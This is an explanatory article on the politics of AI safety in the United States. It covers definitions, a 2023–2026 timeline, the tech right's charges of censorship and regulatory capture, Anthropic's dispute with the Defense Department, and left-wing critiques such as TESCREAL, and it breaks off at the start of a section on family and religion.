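# Is AI safety a left-wing or a right-wing issue, and can AI policies be judged one by one?

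## What AI safety, open models, left and right mean here

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including deliberate misuse and loss of human control. People argue about its politics, mostly in the United States. Some call it a cause of the left, some say it belongs to the right or serves it, and some point to splits inside both parties. Others reject the question, because "AI safety" covers policies as different as testing rules and chip export rules, and a person can support one while opposing another. People on all sides use the main terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

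### AI safety and AI ethics

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system and have no clear way to regain control. Systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, come from how society as a whole adopts the technology. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), companies that build the most advanced systems tend to use a narrower notion of safety in their own safety documents. They focus on misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk and systems whose aims diverge from those of their makers, and leave out most systemic risks.

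AI ethics is work on the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the safety community has historically looked for technical guarantees and worried about long-term threats to human existence, while the ethics community has put fairness, accountability and immediate social effects first.

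The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics depends on the definitions used. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. *Whose Safety?* classifies social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, and acknowledges that this choice partly determines its finding about where research on race ends up.

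Different people often work on AI ethics and AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. By that measure, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged from the other field, and only 32 papers set out to discredit it. The high figure may reflect ordinary specialisation more than hostility, since a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score. The study also found that the fields share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance. Because the researchers often differ, evidence about the politics of one field does not automatically apply to the other,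 so showing that research on algorithmic bias leans left does not show that research on biological weapons does too.

### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, so California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a threshold for the computation used in training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law has a separate category for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Computation is easier to check than a model's abilities, but it is only a rough proxy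 for them. The law is meant to prevent the kinds of harm that concern AI safety. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the statute's text as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send it their requests, so it can watch for abuse, fix faults and cut off users. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep their data to themselves, study the model and adapt it, for instance to a language that large companies neglect. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

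Many people call open-weight models "open source", although the two terms differ. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that anyone can obtain the weights of Meta's Llama models, but the licence restricts their use and Meta has not released the training code. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published six months later, puts the lag at only several months. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, will therefore probably be able to do whatever frontier models can do soon afterwards. This is one reason limits on open weights have become a separate political dispute.

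### Left and right, Democrat and Republican

The terms left and right come from the French parliament after the Revolution of 1789, where radicals sat on the left and aristocrats on the right. The Italian political scientist Norberto Bobbio argued in the 1990s that the distinction is still about equality, which the left seeks to increase and the right is more willing to do without. People arguing about AI usually mean something more specific by these terms.

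"Left" and "right" often refer to views on economic regulation. The left tends to favour more rules for markets and more redistribution, while the right favours fewer rules and lower taxes. Sometimes the terms refer to culture, where the left stresses the equal treatment of minorities and the right stresses religion, family and national tradition. They may also refer to attitudes to business, with the left suspicious of large companies and the right sympathetic to them, or to attitudes to the state. The contrast over the state has never been simple, because conservatives who want a small government commonly also want strong police and armed forces.

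A single policy can be left-wing on one of these measures and right-wing on another. A law that makes chatbot companies check users' ages regulates business and also defends the family. A ban on selling advanced chips to China restricts private trade in the name of national security. Political theorists noticed long ago that a single left-right line does not fit everyone. In 1969 the American libertarian David Nolan drew a chart with two axes, economic freedom and personal freedom, which included people who want the state out of both.

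The Democratic and Republican parties are wide coalitions. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about government, economics, immigration and other subjects. SAN's *Not red or blue* reports that the survey covered more than 10,000 adults in November 2025. Its examples of people whose views don't match their party's usual positions are Democrats who care about a secure border and Republicans who want the government to play a role in healthcare. Only four of the nine groups, two on the right and two on the left, were highly ideological, politically engaged and overwhelmingly partisan, according to FOX 5 NY's *Americans split into 9 political groups in new research*. An earlier edition, Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021), found deep divisions inside both coalitions. Republicans disagreed among themselves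 about business and corporations, low taxes and abortion. The disagreement about business and corporations bears directly on how a party will treat AI companies.

Two groups of conservatives recur in the AI dispute. The tech right are investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who favour fast AI development and light regulation. The populist right are conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want to restrain them to protect workers, families or communities. An accelerationist is anyone who wants AI built and deployed faster with few legal restraints. Many of the tech right fit this description, but the term is not tied to a party. Democrats also differ among themselves. Their winning candidates in November 2026 included at least five backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, as well as moderates such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper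 of North Carolina, as Mesa reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

### Four questions in one phrase

Someone who says "AI safety is left-wing" may be making any of four claims, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

The claim that AI safety is left-wing or right-wing may be about its advocates, meaning how the researchers, campaigners and donors vote, where they give money, and which other causes they support. Biographies and donation records can settle that, but not whether a proposal is good or whether people with other politics have reason to reject it.

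The question may instead be about what party leaders say and do, as shown by speeches, executive orders and votes. Leaders can reverse a party's position quickly, and their voters do not always agree with them. When President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 78 percent of Democratic voters and 64 percent of Republican voters supported it. President Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office.

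Voters' views are therefore a separate matter, and surveys are a better way to measure them than election results. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observe that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, so the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

Finally, the claim may be that a political philosophy implies the policy, so that, for example, a consistent socialist must support safety rules and a consistent libertarian must oppose them. The evidence for this kind of claim is argument. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a case in which opposed philosophies led to the same concern. A British parliamentary report on language models warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. In support,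 it cited both Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder is an outspoken libertarian, and the Open Markets Institute, a leading campaigner against corporate concentration. The firm objected to a government-protected cartel, while the institute feared that dominant companies would use their wealth to influence regulators. Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz and so has a stake in how readers see its position, but the parliamentary report did cite the two submissions together.

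Mehlman and Perault conclude that the real division over AI is between people who trust government to write good rules and people who expect those rules to stifle innovation and protect established companies. This usefully describes one disagreement, but it resembles the old left–right split in attitudes to the state. Their conclusion also dates from May 2024, before Trump's second term.

The four claims can be true or false independently. Even if most AI safety researchers voted Democratic, it would not follow that conservatives should oppose safety testing without a further argument, based on conservative principles, about testing itself.

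### Eight policy questions

"AI safety" also gathers up a number of separate decisions for governments. Eight of them account for most of the American debate:

- Testing before release: should developers have to check their most capable models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them?
- A pause on advanced AI: should governments halt or forbid the development of systems beyond a certain level of ability?
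- Limits on open weights: should the law restrict which models a developer may offer for anyone to download?
- Chip export controls: should the government restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to other countries, above all China?
- Federal preemption: should a national law or order stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws?
- Liability for harm: should AI companies have to pay when their systems contribute to injury or loss?
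- Child-safety rules for chatbots: should companies have to protect minors who talk to their products?
- Data-centre construction: should governments speed up, slow down or attach conditions to the building of the large computing sites that AI requires?

Positions on each question vary by degree. Testing can be compulsory or voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 takes the voluntary approach, inviting companies to give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before wider release. Preemption can be permanent or temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Some people want stricter testing for open-weight models than for closed ones, while others want to exempt open-weight models from the reporting that closed models face.

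Related policy questions are also easy to confuse. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53 requires developers to report on risks but does not impose downstream liability on them. Supporting disclosure therefore does not imply supporting lawsuits. Data centres raise issues that have little to do with what a model can do, such as electricity costs. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned those costs for consumers.

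### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- September 2024: California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
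- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft; Trump signs an order creating a voluntary framework for frontier models.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.
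- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of the House and the Senate in the midterm elections.

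## The view that AI safety belongs to the left

Some supporters of restraint think AI safety belongs on the left and want safety advocates to align themselves with it. Investors and officials on the tech right also place AI safety on the left, but they mean it as an accusation. They say "safety" is a cover for censorship, Democratic politics or the commercial interests of the largest AI companies.

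### The case for joining the left

The friendly version circulated in early 2025 among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. It was a reply to colleagues who hoped to keep AI out of party politics, and it has four steps:

1. AI will change nearly every part of society, and a small movement cannot keep an issue that large out of party politics by choosing its words carefully.
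2. The people who most want AI built quickly have sided with the political right.
3. Opposition to them will therefore gather on the left, where people already distrust big business and favour regulation.
4. Safety advocates should accept this and join in. If they hold back, some other left-wing movement against AI will form and leave them behind.

There was good evidence for the second step at the time. In Lee's interview *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, recorded in December 2024, co-host Dean Ball described how investors such as Marc Andreessen explained their move to Trump. They felt that their deal with the Democrats, in which tech money funded the party's agenda and the party left tech alone, had broken down. Askonas, a political scientist with good contacts among Republicans, added that investors had run short of easy profits in software and had moved into industries with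 far more rules.

By September 2026 the political divide was less clear, because the companies building the most advanced AI and the people pushing for speed were no longer the same group. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for a slowdown, while Trump's allies among venture capitalists dismissed those calls. Elon Musk had belonged to both camps for years, having backed Trump in 2024 and supported California's vetoed safety-testing bill.

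The third step treats opposition to AI as concern about AI safety. Much left-wing hostility to AI has other sources, including the use of artists' work, lost jobs, algorithmic bias and dislike of technology billionaires. It often goes with a belief that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Someone who thinks the technology barely works has little reason to fear losing control of it, so a left-wing movement against AI could grow large without taking any interest in testing whether models can help people make biological weapons.

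Even if the first three steps are correct, the advice in the fourth does not follow. If the left is going to oppose AI anyway, more effort on the left changes little, and safety advocates might achieve more by persuading Republicans. Other participants in the same debate made this point, and one suggested organised labour as a better partner than either party.

A related argument is that AI's effect on jobs would fit the existing political divide. Business owners would gain from automation and manual workers from cheap legal and medical advice, while students and professionals would lose the careers they trained for. These groups already lean towards opposite parties. The argument holds only if AI arrives gradually and replaces office workers well before it replaces drivers and warehouse staff.

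In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest by proposing to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Sanders had argued during 2025 that some of the richest people in the world were pushing AI forward and that workers would lose their jobs as a result. He also repeated warnings from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton that people could lose control of the technology. His argument about wealth and work is plainly left-wing, but the one about control would apply even if a cooperative owned the AI, and a conservative can accept it without sharing any of Sanders's other views.

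### Censorship and "woke AI"

Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, set out much of the hostile case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues mainly on economic grounds that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that markets gather knowledge no central planner can have, and that slowing AI down causes deaths that better medicine and safer cars would have prevented. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" alongside "sustainability", and he describes the thinking behind them as "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". Elsewhere he names "speech control and thought control" as an enemy.

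If AI brings cures sooner, delaying it means that people die who could have been saved, so anyone who proposes delay has to show that it avoids a greater danger. The claim about Communism does not strengthen this economic argument, because an idea's origin does not tell us whether it is true. The list also treats AI safety and AI ethics as the same thing, but an argument against one is not an argument against the other. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped before the list. Andreessen also did not present the dispute as one between parties. The manifesto describes techno-optimists as "not necessarily left wing, although some of us are", and says the same about the right.

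Vice President JD Vance brought the argument into government policy at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his line that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance also promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies police supposed misinformation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of "speech-limiting" regulation.

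In the speech, Vance did support one kind of safety rule, which was stopping predators from reaching children online. He objected to rules about what adults may read and say, such as those that stop an adult from reading an opinion a government considers false. Askonas had predicted this emphasis on censorship two months earlier, telling Lee that someone like Vance would rank China first among AI threats, then censorship, then economic effects, with "AI safety" further down.

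Trump's order of July 2025 turned the complaint about bias into a purchasing rule. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives examples of the bias it targets. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races.

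The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model or its test results, without having to hand over the weights. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

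The order addresses bias, a concern of AI ethics. It does not mention catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A developer could comply fully and still test every new model for dangerous abilities. Safety researchers also make some of the same demands, such as truthfulness and the disclosure of evaluations.

A better argument for linking safety rules with censorship is that if officials must approve a model before its release, they can pressure its maker, and a future administration could use that power to punish opinions it dislikes. This danger is real, and its size depends on how a law defines harm. A law that let officials block models for spreading "misinformation" would invite abuse. The argument is much weaker against a law like California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and large financial losses, and which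 requires companies to publish and report safety information but not to get approval before a release.

### Donors and staff

Another version of the charge is that the people working on AI safety are on the left. Ball told Lee that political donations from ordinary employees of big technology companies looked like Harvard's, with 95 percent going to Democrats. Ball was recalling statistics in conversation and was speaking of big tech as a whole, not of AI safety researchers. If most employees at these companies give to Democrats, then Democrats are building the fast-moving products as well as writing the safety tests, and their donations cannot explain why some of them want to slow down.

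David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026, took Anthropic's connections and its chief executive's politics as signs that the company would not support Trump's agenda. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a feudal warlord. The company had hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute, and Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's AI adviser. It also had ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism.

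That may have been a sensible judgment about the company's loyalties, but it is little evidence of whether its warnings are correct. Politics matters more when an outsider has to take somebody's word. If a researcher says there is a one in ten chance of disaster and cannot show how they got the number, it is reasonable to ask what else they believe and who pays them. But when a researcher reports that a model gave working instructions for an attack, a laboratory run by Republicans can run the same test. The best response to a suspicion of bias is therefore to have people with other politics or other funders repeat the work. The same suspicion applies to Sacks and Andreessen, who invest in young companies that might have to follow the rules.

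### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026 shows how a company can acquire a political label while arguing about something else. The company had been a willing supplier to the military. It partnered with the military software company Palantir in 2024 and released a version of its model Claude for national security customers in 2025, and the armed forces came to use its technology widely.

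The disagreement was over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance within the United States or for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026, after reports that the military had used Claude during the American intervention in Venezuela, Anthropic said it would reassess the relationship, and the department threatened to cancel its contracts.

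Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then set out to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that would have barred firms with military contracts from doing business with it. The company sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, blocked most of the government's measures, and in August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal. A separate designation under a procurement law stayed in force after an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend it. By September the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had meanwhile signed an agreement without the limits Anthropic wanted.

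Both sides gave the dispute a larger meaning. When Hegseth announced in January that the military would use Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, he condemned "woke AI", and Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said the company should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department decide how to use the technology it buys. Anthropic presented its refusal as a principled stand on surveillance and weapons. Lin found that the department's records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, and called this illegal retaliation for speech.

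"Woke" is a poor description of the disagreement between Anthropic and the department. Limits on domestic surveillance have long had support from libertarians and from conservatives who distrust federal agencies. Anthropic's limits were also narrower than a left-wing critic of the military would want, since Amodei suggested in June 2026 that using Claude in military targeting would not in itself break them. The department made a serious argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights, and a person can hold that view whatever the supplier's politics.

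The label had been forming for some time. During 2025, officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was woke, and Anthropic lobbied against the White House's effort to ban state AI laws. The company tried to shed the label, as the title of 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* indicates. But 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., still gave up a planned investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the label.

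### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the most substantial of the tech right's charges, because it concerns what safety rules would do and not only who supports them. Vance made the charge in a speech in Paris (recording on Dailymotion), saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, "we ought to ask" whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. A company with thousands of employees can pay for lawyers, tests and reports that would ruin a company of ten people, so it may welcome rules that burden both.

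Sacks directed the charge at Anthropic in October 2025, in response to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. The essay compared advanced AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied that the company and the administration wanted "the same thing", American leadership in AI and benefits for the public, as quoted in Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO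 refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*.

Neither reply settles much, because a company can believe its own warnings and also profit from them. A bill's text is better evidence than anyone's motives, because it shows which companies must comply, whether costs rise with company size, who writes the standards, and whether established companies get something in return, such as protection from lawsuits.

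SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does fairly well on these points. Its thresholds for computation and revenue put the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals, while a start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model has no duties under the law. This is strong evidence against the claim that SB 53 crushes start-ups, but weaker evidence about its future effects, because training costs fall and a fixed threshold may come to cover smaller companies.

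The charge of regulatory capture was stronger in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to exempt his company and its competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss how to do it. Sacks replied, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to any approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that a manufacturer pays for harm its products cause. Only established companies could benefit from an antitrust exemption, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of one whatever the companies intend.

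Writers on the left were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), in *The New Republic*, called Trump foolish for rejecting regulation and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of capture shows that many people distrust the companies asking for safety rules. It cannot show that the rules are a left-wing project, because people on the left make the same charge.

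Sacks was also less hostile to safety rules than his language suggested. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Bloomberg interview, reports that he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that AI companies should face lawsuits over unsafe products. He also called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. So he opposes licences and antitrust exemptions but is open to some of the disclosure rules that safety advocates have asked for.

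### Whether a worried lab can slow down alone

Sacks replied to the labs that if the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI fear superintelligence, the easiest course is for them to agree "not to build it". Basu reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the point. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

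The labs are in a race. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence, and its rivals may build the dangerous system anyway. How much good it does by stopping depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose four labs each run an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If one lab stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 14.3 percent. If all four slow down enough to halve their own risk, it falls to about 9.6 percent, which is roughly twice the reduction.

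With only two labs, however, the chance starts at about 9.8 percent and falls to about 5 percent whether one lab stops or both halve their risk. Sacks's advice would be fairly good if the industry were a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, as he told Bloomberg it was, but Google and SpaceXAI also build frontier models, and Chinese companies are only some months behind. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the remaining labs speed up to take the customers of the one that stopped.

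An agreement would solve this, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought within days of the labs' appeals. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down, citing the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption. The allegation may fail in court, but it still exposes a problem in Sacks's position, because he told the labs to agree among themselves and also opposed the exemption that would protect them if they did. A law that bound every developer would avoid the problem because the labs would not need an agreement.

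Sacks's alternative, product liability, applies to all the companies at once. Each could have to pay for the harm it causes, so none gains an advantage by being careless. The European Union has chosen a version of this, and Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product whose maker is liable even without fault. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the danger warrants.

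## The view that AI safety belongs to the right or serves it

Some critics on the left think AI safety grew out of an elitist or libertarian philosophy and helps technology companies, whatever its advocates intend. Conservatives who want AI restrained are friendlier to AI safety and say that protecting families, workers and self-government was their cause long before AI. Both groups reject the hope that technology will replace human beings with something better, though they agree on little else.

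### The charge of distraction

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that it focused on speculative disasters and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing.

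*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, revised 2024) records the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers made about each other. Ethics researchers thought the safety community, mostly highly educated white men from well-off backgrounds, was too narrow to judge what mattered to everyone else. They suspected that such people worry about extinction because few other AI harms would affect them. They also complained that safety was absorbing money, students and regulators' time. Safety researchers answered that their critics dismissed future dangers without argument, for instance by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". That dismissal has become harder to defend as models have become more capable, but the complaint about present harms never depended on it.

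AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has made the case more carefully. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today, and to the calculations behind it. If humanity's survival would mean ten trillion future lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten million lives on average, and few programmes for people alive now could save as many. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess about an event that has never happened. Dignity and basic rights cannot be counted this way, so decisions based on the calculation tend to ignore them.

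This is a good objection to longtermism, but a person can support AI safety without being a longtermist. About eight billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, which is reason enough to act even for someone who gives future generations no weight. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is eight, and extinction becomes a priority only if future lives are counted too. So the disagreement is largely about probability, and Bristow and colleagues likewise trace much of the dispute to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. Müller and Spielkamp point out that nobody can measure that probability directly, but this does not show that the risk is small.

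In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Grants and officials' time are more limited than people's concern, however, so the complaint that existential risk draws resources away from immediate harms may still be right.

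### Who benefits from talk of extinction

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that distant catastrophes are convenient for companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore pay for research on superintelligence and look responsible while it avoids questions about its products. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as marketing. AGI means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but the institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to a system's ability to create $100 billion in profits.

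This argument works better against warnings and research grants than against rules. A compulsory test that can delay a product costs money immediately, and parts of the industry have spent heavily to avoid such rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to political spending on AI, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to a network that wants one national law to override state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding rules for frontier laboratories. Anthropic's donation fits the charge of corporate interest, but the size of the investors' donations suggests that the rules they oppose would cost them money.

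There is also little sign that AI safety benefits the political right. Müller and Spielkamp say longtermist ideas suit Silicon Valley and its political allies, especially the current US administration. But in September 2026 Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Müller and Spielkamp's own example of influence involves Democrats. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Chuck Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is a fair reason to ask who advises senators, but it doesn't show that AI safety belongs to the right.

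### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres made the most sweeping criticism in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence". Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias. Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. They coined the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several overlapping movements:

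- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from around 1990.
- **Singularitarianism** expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses human beings.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means a community devoted to clearer reasoning, not the older school of philosophy.
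- **Effective altruism** tries to work out how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives priority to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and that the later movements took over its ideas and many of its members. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their evidence that discriminatory attitudes survived too, including a preoccupation with IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, who is known for his writing on race and intelligence. Gebru and Torres conclude that these beliefs, and the billionaires who hold them, drive the race to build AGI, and that calling the project "safety" lets companies concentrate power and escape responsibility for the harm they do.

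Gebru and Torres put people who fear AI and people who want it faster in the same camp. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that both want digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This accurately describes some prominent people, but that difference leads them to opposite policies. Somebody who thinks AGI will probably be fatal wants governments to stop it, while Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres include in the camp, put "existential risk" on his list of enemies. The camp doesn't follow party lines either, since its wealthy supporters include Peter Thiel, who has backed Trump, and Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor.

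A discreditable origin doesn't make a claim false, and that applies here as it does to Andreessen's charge of Communism. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. Bristow and colleagues report the same reply from researchers inside and outside the safety community, who said that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The history is still useful for deciding what to check. For example, if a movement has long prized intelligence above other human qualities, outsiders have reason to ask whose interests it overlooks.

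Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because someone has specified the load it must carry. A system meant to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can write a complete set of tests. They recommend building tools for defined tasks, with safety procedures for each. A developer can still test a general model for particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, but passing those tests does not show that the model is safe in every use. This is an argument about safety, and it would justify stricter limits than most safety laws contain.

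The two fields have more in common on policy than in philosophy. Bristow and colleagues found that people in both fields support many of the same proposals, want companies to assess the effects of their systems, and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Legislators can address the concerns of both fields in one law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks.

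### Family and religion

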